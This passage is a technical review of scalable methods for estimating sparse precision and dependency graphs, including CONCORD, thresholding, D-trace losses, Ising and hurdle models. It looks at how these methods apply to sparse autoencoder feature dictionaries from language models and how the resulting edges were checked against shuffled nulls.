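The trace term is a sum of prediction errors. If vᵢ is the variance left in feature i after predicting it from the others with coefficients −Θij/Θii, then

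tr(ΘSΘ) = Σ Θii² vᵢ

CONCORD therefore fits all p regressions together. Each pair of features shares one entry of Θ, so its two regressions cannot give conflicting results about the edge, as separate regressions can.

Minimising this objective doesn't require inverting a matrix. The gradient of the first term needs only the p reciprocals 1/Θii, and the gradient of the trace term, SΘ + ΘS, needs only products of the sparse matrix Θ and the known matrix S. The objective measures squared prediction errors, so it doesn't assume Gaussian data, but the edges in the resulting graph still describe linear relationships.

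CONCORD no longer guarantees that Θ is positive definite, because its logarithms only keep the diagonal entries positive. A program can still check each pair without an edge by testing whether |(SΘ + ΘS)ij| ≤ λ, the condition under which an entry can stay at zero. But this condition adds up many covariances, so comparing each Sij with the penalty no longer splits the problem into exact blocks.

### A false edge to a near-duplicate

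The CONCORD objective can also create false edges even with unlimited data and no penalty. For fixed coefficients, −2 log Θii + Θii² vᵢ is minimised at Θii = 1/√vᵢ, but the diagonal entry of the true precision matrix is 1/vᵢ. If all the features are equally predictable, this only rescales Θ and leaves the partial correlations correct. Otherwise, the regressions for i and j require different values of the entry they share, and the fitted value is a compromise between them.

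Near-duplicate features are far more predictable than other features. Suppose B and B′ correlate at 0.95, A and B correlate at 0.5, and A correlates with B′ only through B.

| Pair | True partial correlation | CONCORD, no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B–B′ | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| A–B′ | 0 | 0.06 |

A false edge of 0.06 is a third as strong as the true edge between A and B. Rescaling every feature so that its unpredictable part has a variance of one would remove the error. The scaled lasso estimates the variances needed for this rescaling, but it requires another round of regressions.

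### HP-CONCORD

Koanantakool and colleagues built HP-CONCORD to minimise the objective across many machines. At each step, the program moves Θ against the gradient and then shrinks its off-diagonal entries towards zero. Most of the computation goes into the product ΘS. The Cov variant computes S once and multiplies it by Θ at every step. The Obs variant multiplies Θ by the data and then multiplies the result by the data again, so it never forms S.

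If the program takes s steps, tries t step sizes at each, and keeps an average of d nonzero entries per row of Θ, the numbers of operations are

- Cov: 2np² + 2dp²(st + 1)
- Obs: 2np²s + 2dnp(st + 1)

Cov always needs fewer multiplications per step than Obs when there are more tokens than features. These formulas assume dense data, but the conclusion also holds for sparse activations. For the Gemma 2 27B dictionary, with a billion tokens and ten edges per feature, Cov would need about 190 billion multiplications per step and Obs up to 200 trillion.

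Both variants need a lot of memory. Cov stores three dense p × p matrices and Obs stores two, along with copies of the data. At 1.28 million variables, two such matrices take 26 TB in 64-bit numbers, which HP-CONCORD spread over 1,024 machines with 64 GB each. At 34 million features, they would take about 18 PB. BigQUIC needed only 32 GB for a million variables.

Machines that share a calculation this way also spend much of their time exchanging data. HP-CONCORD reduces that time by storing several copies of the matrices, which made one test with 40,000 variables five times faster.

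HP-CONCORD's largest fit, with 1.28 million variables, took about 17 minutes, but it used only 100 samples and the true graph was a chain. On a single machine, HP-CONCORD matched BigQUIC's speed on chains and was about ten times faster on random graphs with 40,000 variables averaging 60 neighbours each.

Its edges were also accurate. On random graphs with 10,000 to 160,000 variables and a quarter as many samples, 99.2% to 99.9% of its reported edges were true. For BigQUIC, the range was 99.5% to 99.8%, on graphs with up to 80,000 variables. But these are the best results over a range of penalties, and they don't include the share of true edges that each method found. With a heavy penalty, a method can score nearly perfectly by reporting only the strongest edges, so we can learn little about weak edges from this test.

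Koanantakool and colleagues also fitted graphs to 91,282 points on the surface of the brain, close to the size of the Gemma 2 27B dictionary. They averaged scans of 1,200 people, fitted one graph for each of 88 combinations of λ and λ₂ at about 37 minutes per graph, and divided every graph into regions. They then compared the regions with a published brain map that draws on several other kinds of data.

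The best matches scored 0.24 for the left hemisphere and 0.27 for the right, on a scale where identical maps score 1. The regions included an area for hearing and one for eye movement, which a thresholded covariance matrix missed. However, a standard clustering method applied to the HP-CONCORD graph also missed them, so part of the improvement came from the clustering. Stronger evidence is that the graph separated the two hemispheres and mostly connected neighbouring points, even though the program had no location data. As with BigQUIC's brain data, this is better evidence for the large groups than for any individual edge.

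### When thresholding gives the exact edges

Soft-thresholding moves every covariance towards zero by λ and sets those no larger than λ to zero. For standardised features, let T be the resulting matrix, with ones on its diagonal. Its nonzero off-diagonal entries are the links used in exact screening. Normally the links determine only the blocks, and a solver has to find the edges. Fattahi and Sojoudi (2017), in *Graphical Lasso and Thresholding*, prove that the links are exactly the edges of the graphical lasso, with an unpenalised diagonal, if three conditions hold:

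- Some choice of values for the unlinked pairs turns T into a positive definite matrix whose inverse is zero for those pairs.
- For every link, the entry of that inverse has the opposite sign to the entry of T.
- The values filled in for unlinked pairs are small enough. The largest value possible for that pattern of links must not exceed the smallest gap λ − |Sij| among the unlinked pairs.

These conditions are much easier to check when the links form no cycles. The value filled in for an unlinked pair is then the product of the entries of T along the path between the two features, so it is never larger than the square of the largest link. If that square is no larger than the smallest gap, and T is positive definite, the formula that Wang, Ying and Palomar use for bridges gives the whole solution. The diagonal entries of Θ start at 1. Each link gets Θij = −Tij / (1 − Tij²) and adds Tij² /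 (1 − Tij²) to the diagonal entries of its two features. Checking the conditions and computing Θ takes about p² operations.

In the chain from the Golden Gate Bridge feature through San Francisco to start-ups, adjacent features have a correlation of 0.5 and the two outer features have a correlation of 0.25. At λ = 0.3, the chain has two links, each with T = 0.2. The filled-in value for the bridge and start-ups is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is smaller than the gap of 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05, so the condition holds. The formula gives −0.208 for both links, 1.042 for the diagonal entries of the two outer features and 1.083 for that of San Francisco. Both partial correlations are 0.20, exactly as in the graphical lasso.

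Below λ = 0.25, the bridge and start-up features are also linked, and the three links form a cycle. The formula is then no longer exact, but a program can still compute it as an approximation.

### Completing the matrix

Zhang and colleagues replace the formula with a calculation that allows cycles. They look for the covariance matrix with the largest determinant among those that agree with T on every link. Its inverse is zero for every unlinked pair, so the calculation fills in the missing covariances without adding edges.

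A graph with cycles still has a closed-form completion if it is chordal, meaning that every cycle of four or more features has an edge between two features that aren't neighbours in the cycle. For any other graph, Zhang and colleagues add edges until it is chordal, then adjust the covariances on the added edges until the matching entries of Θ are zero. The added edges are the fill-in of a Cholesky factorisation. If there are few of them, this step takes time nearly proportional to p and memory proportional to p. Finding the original edges still takes about p² operations, but many processors can share that work.

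On a laptop, the full procedure took about 46 minutes for 105,676 variables. A problem with 201,062 variables took 67 minutes, but the program already had a list of candidate edges that included every true one. Zhang and colleagues proved a bound on the number of conjugate-gradient steps that doesn't grow with p but does grow with the spread of the eigenvalues of Θ, and near-duplicates make that spread much larger.

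Completion handles cycles, but it cannot be used to tell when a link is not an edge. The true partial correlation between the bridge and start-up features is zero, and the table shows each method's estimate of it.

| λ | Graphical lasso | Completion | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.13 |

At λ = 0.2, the link between the two has T = 0.05, but San Francisco accounts for 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Completion therefore requires a negative edge to lower 0.09 to 0.05. The sign condition rules out this case because the observed correlation is positive.

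### Thresholding a feature dictionary

Thresholding performs well on sparse random graphs. Fattahi and Sojoudi compared their formula with QUIC, which solves the graphical lasso exactly, and chose λ to give about the right number of edges.

| Variables | True edges found, formula | True edges found, graphical lasso | Time, formula | Time, QUIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 59% | 59% | 0.1 seconds | 3 seconds |
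| 20,000 | 96% | 97% | 37 seconds | 28 minutes |
| 80,000 | 100% | not finished | 24 minutes | over 4 hours |

The edges in these graphs are fairly weak, with most partial correlations no larger than a third, and the penalty shrinks the links further. The formula's error bound is lower when the shrunken links are small, and it falls exponentially as the shortest cycle gets longer. In a test on a single ring of variables with strong correlations, the error was negligible once the ring had six members. However, features of one topic can correlate strongly with one another and form many triangles, the shortest cycles possible. For the bridge triangle at λ = 0.1, the bound on the error in each covariance condition is 0.41, about four times the penalty, which is too loose to be useful.

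When real data are strongly correlated, the graph matches the graphical lasso's closely only if λ is very large. For 140 brain regions, fewer than 10% of the edges differed from the graphical lasso's when λ was above 0.35. For road traffic measured at 1,049 stations, where neighbouring stations record nearly the same flow, the two graphs agreed only when λ was above about 0.97.

Near-duplicate features behave like neighbouring stations. If a component contains a pair with a correlation of 0.95 and at least one unlinked pair, the test for graphs without cycles can hold only when λ is at least about 0.35. Near-duplicates also create cycles, because any third feature whose correlation with each of them exceeds λ completes a triangle.

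A hub is harmless as long as its children have no links to one another. Suppose a general feature has a correlation of 0.1 with each of 1,000 children. The children are related only through this parent, so they correlate with one another at 0.01. At λ = 0.03, thresholding finds only the 1,000 true edges. At λ = 0.005, it also links all 499,500 pairs of children. The graphical lasso adds none of these extra edges, because the parent accounts for 0.009 of each correlation between children and the remaining 0.001 is below λ.

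Thresholding also misses the negative edge between "labrador" and "poodle", as any correlation screen does.

Fattahi and Sojoudi acknowledge that their results may not apply when there are so many samples that λ should be close to zero. A dictionary sampled over a billion tokens is such a case. When their conditions fail, thresholding returns shrunken correlations rather than direct dependence. Researchers can still use the thresholded result as a starting point for an exact solver. Doing so made QUIC up to 2.35 times faster in Fattahi and Sojoudi's tests.

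### Quadratic losses

Another group of methods minimises the D-trace loss,

½ tr(ΘSΘ) − tr(Θ) + λ Σ|Θij|

This loss resembles CONCORD's, but it replaces the logarithms with the sum of the diagonal entries, which removes CONCORD's error with near-duplicates. Without a penalty, its minimum is exactly the inverse of S when that inverse exists, so A and B′ in the earlier example would have no edge between them. The estimate may still fail to be positive definite when the sample is small.

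The quadratic loss also handles noise better than the likelihood in the simple earlier example, where noise creates a false edge between the bridge and start-up features. Each method can remove that edge by raising its own penalty, but doing so weakens the two true edges, which start at 0.43.

| Method | True edges when the false edge disappears |
|---|---|
| Neighbourhood regression | 0.39 |
| D-trace loss | 0.39 |
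| CONCORD | 0.37 |
| Graphical lasso | 0.31 |

Wang and Jiang (2019), in *An efficient ADMM algorithm for high dimensional precision matrix estimation*, minimise the D-trace loss with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which keeps two copies of Θ, fits one to the data, applies the penalty to the other and gradually forces them to match. They derive a formula that lets the fitting step run in about np² operations when there are few samples, compared with p³ for the same step in the graphical lasso.

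With 500 to 2,000 variables and 200 samples, their estimates were about as close to the true Θ as the graphical lasso's. The largest data set had 7,128 genes from 47 leukaemia patients. A series of fits to it took about 45 minutes, while the standard graphical lasso software ran out of memory.

*MARS* (Li, Jiang and Sun, 2021) solves the same problem faster by fitting only a small set of entries, checking the conditions for all the others and adding any that fail. The same repair makes a correlation screen safe. The paper compares MARS with the graphical lasso on graphs of 1,000 variables with 400 samples, choosing λ by cross-validation for both. On a graph where most variables had four neighbours, each method found 81% of the true nonzero entries, but MARS reported about 8,400 off-diagonal entries and the graphical lasso about 12,700. With eight neighbours, MARS found 54% of the true entries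 and the graphical lasso 57%, and MARS again reported far fewer entries in total.

In simulations with about 5,000 variables, MARS fitted models at 50 values of λ in 19 to 36 seconds. On data for 22,283 genes from breast cancer patients, Li and colleagues report that it can be more than 20 times faster than the graphical lasso software.

Much of the speed of both programs comes from having far fewer samples (n) than variables (p). Wang and Jiang's formula works with a matrix that has min(n, p) columns, and MARS replaces a p × p unknown with a p × n one. In a dictionary, the samples are tokens and outnumber the features, so neither shortcut would save anything. The repair loop in MARS would still help because it depends on Θ being sparse rather than on n being small.

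### Learned solvers

GLAD and uGLAD use neural networks to speed up the optimisation. As Shrivastava and Chajewska describe it, GLAD runs a graphical lasso algorithm for a fixed number of steps and uses small neural networks to set the penalty and the threshold for each entry along the way. It learns to set them from examples whose true graph is known. Its estimate stays symmetric and positive definite, which CONCORD and the D-trace loss do not guarantee. *GLAD* (2019) also tested a version based on ADMM, which needed more parameters and recovered graphs less well.

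Nobody has a feature dictionary with a known dependency graph, so GLAD would have to train on simulated graphs. If these contained few hubs or mutually exclusive siblings, the learned thresholds could remove edges at hubs or between such siblings from a real dictionary's graph, and the output would not show that they were missing. uGLAD avoids this problem by training on the graphical lasso's loss for the data being analyzed.

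Neither method removes the main obstacle, which is the size of the matrices. Both take the full covariance matrix as input. A network that chooses better thresholds reduces the number of steps, but each step still uses matrices of the same size.

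## Do missing edges mean independence when features are mostly zero?

Two mostly-zero features with no edge between them can still depend on each other strongly, because a missing edge means only that no linear relation remains after adjusting for the other features. Two features that are independent given the rest can also get an edge. Models designed for on/off or mostly-zero data avoid some of these errors, but their largest published uses involve tens of thousands of variables at most. The dictionary itself, the topic of the text and the similarity of neighbouring tokens also produce misleading edges, and each needs its own remedy.

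### Hidden dependence and false edges

In the samples from the Gemma 2 27B dictionary, 99.897% of the values were zero and the rest were positive. Because such data are not Gaussian, *preliminary results on building graphs from saes* says its output is not a true precision graph. But a precision matrix exists for any data with an invertible covariance matrix. *A Partial Correlation Spike-and-Slab Estimator for Sparse Gaussian Graphical Models* (2026) calls its graph a partial correlation network, and calls it a Gaussian graphical model only if the variables are Gaussian.

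Suppose that when feature A is off, feature B fires on 10% of tokens with an activation of 1. When A is on, B fires on only 2% of tokens, but with an activation of 5. B's average activation is 0.1 either way, so the covariance is zero and the graph has no edge between A and B, even though B fires five times as often when A is off.

False edges arise when a feature's strength matters less than whether it fires. Suppose B fires on one token in 100, with an activation of 1 or 3 equally often. A and C each fire on half of those tokens, independently of each other, and nowhere else. A straight-line prediction from B's activation is too low for both A and C when B fires weakly, and too high for both when it fires strongly. These shared errors give A and C a partial correlation of 0.17. If we replace B's activation with 1 whenever it fires, the partial correlation is exactly zero.

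### Trees and cycles

On/off patterns do not solve the problem in general. Loh and Wainwright (2012), in *Structure estimation for discrete graphical models*, studied when the inverse covariance matrix of discrete variables matches their true graph. For on/off variables xᵢ, equal to 0 or 1, the simplest such model is the Ising model:

P(x) ∝ exp(Σ θᵢxᵢ + Σ θᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ)

Two features share an edge if θᵢⱼ is not zero. Loh and Wainwright proved that if the graph is a tree, meaning it has no cycles, Θ is zero for every pair without an edge. In any graph, Θ is also zero for two features if removing a single other feature would disconnect them. So if every path between two topics runs through one feature, on/off data give no false edges between them.

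Cycles break this match. Loh and Wainwright computed Θ for four variables with every θᵢ at 0.1 and every edge at θᵢⱼ = 2.

| True graph | Entries of Θ for edges | Entries for other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chain 1–2–3–4 | −3.59, −4.77, −3.59 | 0 |
| Cycle, with 1–4 added | −5.37 | −0.17 |

The cycle's false edges have partial correlations of only 0.003, compared with 0.10 for the true ones. But these variables are on about 98% of the time, and false edges can be much stronger when features are rare. Suppose the probability of a pattern is proportional to a product with a factor of 0.001 for each feature that fires and a factor of 100 for each edge whose two features both fire. Each feature in the cycle then fires on about one token in 750. The true edges have partial correlations of 0.14, and the false ones have partial correlations of 0.04, almost a third as strong.

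This happens because the effects of two neighbours multiply instead of adding. Feature 1 fires on 0.1% of tokens when neither of its neighbours, 2 and 4, fires, on 9% when one of them does, and on 91% when both do. A linear regression adds the two effects, so its prediction is far too low when both fire. Feature 3 often fires on those tokens as well, so the regression makes up for the shortfall by giving feature 3 a positive coefficient.

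Adding the product x₂x₄ to the regression lets it match all of these cases, and the coefficient on feature 3 falls to zero. Loh and Wainwright prove that adding enough products always recovers the correct graph, but choosing them requires knowing the graph. In their cycle, adding x₁x₃ to the covariance matrix makes the inverse's entry for variables 2 and 4 exactly zero. But the entry for variables 1 and 3, which also have no edge between them, is about 1,090, while the entries for true edges are about −20.

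Without knowing the graph, a program would have to regress each feature on the products of up to d others, where d is the largest number of neighbours any feature has. With p features, there are about pᵈ such products, and 131,072 features have 8.6 billion pairs alone. Loh and Wainwright shorten the list by keeping only the features most correlated with the target, 2.5 times as many as it has neighbours in their simulations. At that ratio, a target with four neighbours has 385 predictors, and one with ten has 7.1 million. The shortlist misses the same edges as any other correlation screen.

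Loh and Wainwright warn that the graphical lasso is generally inconsistent for graphs with cycles. A larger sample therefore makes the false edges easier to detect instead of removing them.

### Ising models

Fitting the Ising model itself handles cycles without any products. Its normalising constant is a sum over 2ᵖ patterns, but a program can avoid it by fitting a logistic regression for each feature:

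log-odds that feature i fires = θᵢ + Σⱼ θᵢⱼxⱼ

A lasso penalty on the couplings θᵢⱼ then selects the neighbours. Loh and Wainwright cite a proof that, under certain conditions, this method recovers the graph with a number of samples proportional to d³ log p. In their simulations with up to 256 variables, the method needed about as many samples as linear regression with products.

Couplings also give mutual exclusion much more weight than partial correlations do. Suppose two features each fire on one token in 1,000 in a sample of a billion tokens, and all other features are ignored. If the two share a tenth of their firings, their correlation is 0.1 and their coupling is about 4.8. If they never fire together, their correlation is −0.001, but their coupling is about −7.6, even if we count half a joint firing to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. A ranking by absolute coupling would therefore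 put exclusions near the top. The lasso can still delete them, because it keeps a coupling only if the covariance that coupling would explain is large enough to offset the penalty.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) fits an Ising model to SAE features. The paper predicts strong negative couplings between features that divide one concept into regions that rarely overlap. The letter and digit features for base64 should have such a coupling. But features for unrelated concepts can also exclude each other, so a negative coupling doesn't show that two features belong to the same concept.

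The paper compared five measures on nine features from a Llama 3.1 8B dictionary, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings separated the three groups clearly, while raw correlations and decoder similarity did not. A simple conditional co-firing rate worked about as well as the couplings. The paper did not test partial correlations, so the comparison does not show whether an Ising model improves on a linear dependency graph.

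For the Ising model, the theorem that equates zero couplings with conditional independence requires every on/off pattern to be possible. A TopK SAE, which keeps exactly k features active on each token, rules out most patterns. A "labrador" feature that never fires without "dog" also rules out every pattern with "labrador" on and "dog" off. The Ising model also has only pairwise couplings, so it can't represent two features that fire together in code but exclude each other in prose.

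Fitting a logistic regression takes much more computation than fitting a linear one, because the covariance matrix is not enough to fit it. For the Gemma 2 27B dictionary and a billion tokens, one pass over the nonzero activations for every feature's regression takes about 18 quadrillion operations, 10,000 times as many as one round of linear checks. A program can avoid most of this work, because the prediction for a feature is the same on every token where none of its current neighbours fires. With ten neighbours that each fire on one token in 1,000, the program has to revisit only about 1% of the tokens.

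Restricting the graph also saves work. *Minimax entropy* (2025) shows that Ising models on trees, and on a slightly larger class of sparse networks, have exact solutions. Its optimal tree for a population of neurons contains 0.02% of the possible pairs, which implies about 10,000 neurons. But a tree over a dictionary would have to omit at least one edge from every cycle, including every triangle of related features.

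### Ranks and hurdle models

On/off patterns discard how strongly a feature fires. The nonparanormal model keeps this information by assuming that each variable would be Gaussian after some increasing transformation. Increasing transformations don't change ranks, so a program can estimate the correlations from ranks and pass them to the graphical lasso. Müller and Czado (2017) explain in *Dependence Modeling in Ultra High Dimensions with Vine Copulas* that the individual distributions then no longer need to be Gaussian, but the dependence between them still does. Their own model allows other kinds of dependence and handled just over 2,000 variables.

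Both approaches work best with continuous data, and a feature that fires on one token in 1,000 has 99.9% of its values tied at zero. The usual formula for the correlation is sin(πτ/2), where τ is the share of token pairs that the two features rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. If tied pairs count as neither, two identical features that fire this rarely have a τ of 0.002 and an estimated correlation of 0.003. Leaving out the ties raises τ to 1, but the formula then no longer holds for other pairs of features.

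A better fix treats each zero as a hidden value below a threshold. If two features each fire on one token in 1,000, and a tenth of each feature's firings coincide with the other's, their hidden values have a correlation of about 0.6. This approach suits a ReLU SAE, which computes a number for each feature and replaces negative numbers with zero. Those numbers cause a different problem, described next.

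Biologists face similar data when they measure genes in single cells, because many genes show no activity in a given cell. McDavid, Gottardo and colleagues (2016), in *Graphical Models for Zero-Inflated Single Cell Gene Expression*, use a hurdle model, which describes both whether a gene is on and how active it is. If y holds the activity levels and v the on/off pattern, the model is

log f(y) = vᵀGv + vᵀHy − ½yᵀKy − C

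G links genes' on/off states, K links their activity levels, and H links one gene's state to another's level. C is the normalising constant. Each pair of genes has four parameters: one in G, one in K and two in H. The two genes are conditionally independent only if all four are zero. McDavid and colleagues fit a regression for each gene with a group penalty that keeps or drops all four together.

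In a simulated network of 500 genes with 100 samples, more than 20% of the edges inferred by each method were false, except for those inferred by the hurdle model. Most of the simulations drew data from the hurdle model, which gave it an advantage, but it also held up when the data departed from its assumptions. When only on/off links existed, logistic regression did better because it had fewer parameters to estimate.

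The choice of model can change almost the whole graph. McDavid and colleagues fitted Gaussian, logistic and hurdle models to 4,431 gene transcripts in 65 mouse cells. The Gaussian and logistic graphs shared only 0.08% of their possible edges, while the hurdle graph shared 21% with the Gaussian graph and 1% with the logistic one. There were too few cells to tell which graph was right. In a second data set, with 65 genes in 465 human cells, the logistic graph had mostly negative edges. One of these edges matched a known antagonism between two genes, which the other graphs missed.

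*Directed Graphical Models and Causal Discovery for Zero-Inflated Data* (Yu, Drton and Shojaie, 2020) extends the hurdle approach to directed edges. It shows that, under a weak assumption, zero-inflated data are enough to identify the direction of every edge, whereas Gaussian data generally are not. But the method assumes that some variables act on others, and features in the same dictionary don't act on each other.

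| Method | Main assumption | Added cost or difficulty | Large published use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ising, logistic regressions | Pairwise links between on/off states | Repeated passes over tokens | Dictionary of 32,768 features |
| Ising on a tree | No cycles | Little, but drops edges | About 10,000 neurons |
| Nonparanormal | Gaussian after transformation | Ties at zero | 500 simulated genes |
| Hurdle model | Gaussian levels when on | Four parameters per pair | 4,431 transcripts |

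### Edges the dictionary creates

Even a perfect statistical model would find edges that come from the SAE rather than the text. The Llama dictionary computes 32,768 features from an activation vector with only 4,096 entries. Before ReLU or TopK sets some of them to zero, the features' values, called pre-activations, are linear functions of that vector. If W holds the encoder weights and Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the activation vectors, the pre-activations have covariance

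WΣₓWᵀ

The rank of this matrix is at most 4,096, so at least 28,672 linearly independent combinations of the pre-activations never vary. The matrix therefore has no inverse, however many tokens the sample contains. The graphical lasso would still return a graph, but each feature could be predicted equally well in many ways, and the penalty would determine which one was used.

Setting values to zero usually makes the covariance matrix invertible, but linear relations among the pre-activations can still create edges. Suppose an activation vector has two independent Gaussian entries with equal variance, and three features with no bias point in directions 120 degrees apart. Their pre-activations always sum to zero. After ReLU, each pair of features has a correlation of −0.31 and a partial correlation of −0.44, so the graph has three strong edges even though the entries of the activation vector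 are independent. Such edges are probably weaker in real dictionaries, where features fire far less often.

Non-negative activations also make some features mutually exclusive. A feature's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that varies in both directions. If the quantity is Gaussian with a mean of zero, the two activations have a correlation of −0.47. Dorrell attributes such opposed pairs to the way non-negativity and the activation penalty interact with the data. The same penalty discourages any two overlapping features from activating together, including the general and specific features in absorption.

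TopK also forces exactly k features to fire on every token, so each feature's on/off covariances with all the others add up to minus its own variance. A feature that covaries positively with one feature must therefore covary negatively with at least one other. Because of this constraint, the on/off covariance matrix has no inverse either.

To look for these edges, a researcher could run the SAE on random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, then estimate a second graph. If an edge had the same strength in both graphs, the researcher could explain it without referring to how particular concepts appear together in text.

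### Topics and other hidden causes

The topic or format of a document can make thousands of features correlate without being a feature itself. Suppose 10% of the tokens come from biology texts, and two features each fire on 1% of those tokens and on 0.01% of all others, independently of each other within each group. In a billion tokens, they fire together about 10,000 times instead of the 1,200 expected by chance, so their correlation is 0.008.

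If 1,000 features follow this pattern, each pair's partial correlation falls to 0.0009, because the other features together reveal most of the topic. But the graphical lasso still gives all 499,500 pairs an edge at any λ below 0.008, and a billion tokens would be enough data to justify a λ well below that.

The mathematics is the same as for cutting a graph into blocks, with the hidden causes outside the block. They subtract a matrix from the true Θ of the observed features, and its rank is at most the number of hidden causes. Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2010), in *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization*, therefore estimate Θ as R − L, where R is sparse and L has low rank. Their method minimises

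−log det(R − L) + tr(S(R − L)) + λ(γ Σ|Rij| + tr L)

R − L must be positive definite, and L can have no negative eigenvalues. The first penalty makes R sparse, the penalty on the trace of L keeps the rank of L low, and γ sets the balance between the two penalties. The edges are the nonzero off-diagonal entries of R.

The split is not always unique, which Wainwright (2012), in *Discussion*, calls a major challenge. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that the method works if each feature has few neighbours and each hidden cause affects many features. They show that it can work even when the numbers of samples, hidden causes and observed variables are all of the same order.

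A broad topic fits the second condition well, but a missing concept that affects only two or three features does not, so the false edges it creates are likely to stay in R. Near-duplicates and hubs make the first condition harder to meet. If the eleven San Francisco features all link to one another, the method may move their shared activity into L and delete true edges between them.

The method also needs a lot of memory and computation. L is generally dense, and the standard solvers compute all the eigenvalues of a p × p matrix at each step, which takes about p³ operations. L takes less memory if its rank is small, but it can connect features in different blocks, so comparing each covariance with λ no longer splits the problem exactly into separate blocks.

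Another option, which takes much less computation, is to add known properties of each document, such as its source, topic and format, to every neighbourhood regression. McDavid and colleagues allow such variables without penalising them. Adding them removes only the effects of causes that the researcher recorded, and in an ordinary lasso it removes only the linear effects.

Another check is to compare graphs estimated from different text collections. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* compared general web text with a biology collection and found some structure common to both graphs and some specific to each. Edges that appear in only one collection may depend on its topics. This is less likely for edges that appear in both, although a hidden cause common to the two collections, such as document format, could still produce them.

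### Neighbouring tokens

All of these methods treat tokens as independent samples, but a feature for biology may stay active for a whole paragraph. For two unrelated features, the variance of their sample correlation is roughly

(1/n) Σₖ ρᵢ(k)ρⱼ(k)

Here ρᵢ(k) is the correlation between feature i's activations k tokens apart, and the sum runs over both earlier and later tokens. If both features have ρ(k) = 0.9ᵏ, the sum is about 9.5, so a billion tokens estimate the correlation only as precisely as about 105 million independent ones would. The typical chance correlation rises from 0.00003 to 0.0001. If either feature fires on isolated tokens, the sum is close to one and the typical chance correlation stays near 0.00003. A single λ will therefore let through more false edges between features for topics and styles than between features for particular words.

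Stability selection can miss this problem. Splitting the tokens at random puts parts of the same documents in both halves, so an accidental link from one long document can appear in both. Assigning each whole document to one half avoids this. Keeping one token from each 1,024-token passage makes the samples nearly independent, but it reduces a billion tokens to 977,000. A feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens would then appear only about ten times.

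A token-by-token graph also misses links between features on neighbouring tokens, such as a feature for "Golden" and a feature for "Gate". Adding each feature's activation on the previous token would reveal these links but double the number of variables.

Some newer SAEs use the order of tokens during training. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* lists two, T-SAE and TFA, which are meant to recover features that describe longer stretches of text. Such features should make it easier to adjust for topic, but the same amount of text would then provide fewer independent samples.

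## What have graphs of real dictionaries shown, and how were their edges checked?

Researchers have estimated dependency graphs for dictionaries of up to 131,072 features, and the largest graph has tens of thousands of edges that chance does not explain. Its most repeatable edges link near-duplicate features and features for common grammar. Other graphs link features that fire together, without controlling for the other features, and some researchers have tested these graphs by changing features inside the model. The tests support some groups of features well but individual edges only weakly. None of the checks measured how many true edges were lost in screening. A dictionary trained from a different random seed would also lack many of the same features.

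### A graph with shuffled nulls

*preliminary results on building graphs from saes* describes graphs for models from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 2 27B. The largest covers the 131,072 features of one Gemma Scope dictionary, for layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B, and uses random passages from FineWeb, a collection of web text. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take 200 activation samples per feature and compute the correlations between features.
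2. Test each correlation for significance, and shortlist up to k of each feature's strongest partners.
3. Predict each feature from its shortlist with a lasso, tuning the penalty for each feature.
4. Keep an edge only if both features' regressions select it.
5. Repeat this on 30 random samples, and run it each time on a shuffled copy of the data as well.

The shuffle reorders each feature's activations separately. Every feature keeps its firing rate and its activation strengths but loses any relation to the others, so every edge in a shuffled copy is due to chance. The table shows how many edges appeared in each number of samples.

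| Samples containing the edge | Edges found | Expected by chance | Estimated share due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| At least 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| At least 5 | 15,165 | 1 | 0.007% |
| At least 10 | 5,286 | 0 | 0 |
| At least 20 | 1,389 | 0 | 0 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 | 0 |

The author accepted an estimated error rate of up to 10% and so kept the 57,047 edges that appeared at least twice. With these edges, each feature has 0.9 neighbours on average.

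The estimates in the top two rows can't both be right. If about 55,000 of the edges that appeared at least twice are real, then at least that many of all 204,609 edges are real, and chance accounts for at most 73% of them. The mismatch arises because the shuffled copies produced more one-off edges than the real data, about 194,000 compared with 148,000. Real neighbours may take up places on the shortlists that chance partners fill in shuffled data. This makes the estimate for one-off edges too pessimistic, but it is no reason to doubt the edges the author kept.

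Chance edges are also concentrated in a small share of the pairs. Each shuffled copy produced about 6,600 edges. If these had been spread evenly over all 8.6 billion pairs, only about two would have appeared in more than one copy, but nearly 2,000 did. The error bound for stability selection assumes an even spread, so a null measured from shuffled copies is a better guide here.

The small samples probably limit which edges can appear in all 30. If "200 activation samples" means 200 tokens, the average feature fires in about one sample in five, and a feature would have to fire on about 2% of all tokens to have an even chance of appearing in every sample. A correlation would also have to reach roughly 0.3 to stand out among 131,071 possible partners, so "labrador" and "dog", with a correlation of 0.1, would usually fail the screen. Two rare features that each fire once in a sample, on the same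 token, have a correlation of exactly 1, which would explain why so many edges appear only once.

The 302 edges found in every sample fit this account. They join 227 features, and the clearest separate groups are for very common words: nine features for possessive pronouns, nine for forms of "to be", seven for "which", "who" and "that" followed by verbs, and five for "has been". Another 98 features form one large component, which was split into communities by an algorithm that looks for densely connected groups. These communities are less coherent than the separate groups. Some mix technical jargon, legal language and code, and one covers uses of the number 2 as a prefix.

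Most of the remaining groups are tiny and appear to be duplicates with very similar decoder directions. Across all stable edges, however, edge strength was only weakly related to the cosine similarity between decoder directions. These directions therefore help find duplicates but provide little information about the other edges.

The author calls the work a proof of concept. It used only one shuffled copy per sample, and several of its settings still need testing. A stable edge has recurred only across samples from the same dataset, and the author cautions that this does not show its features are faithful to the model.

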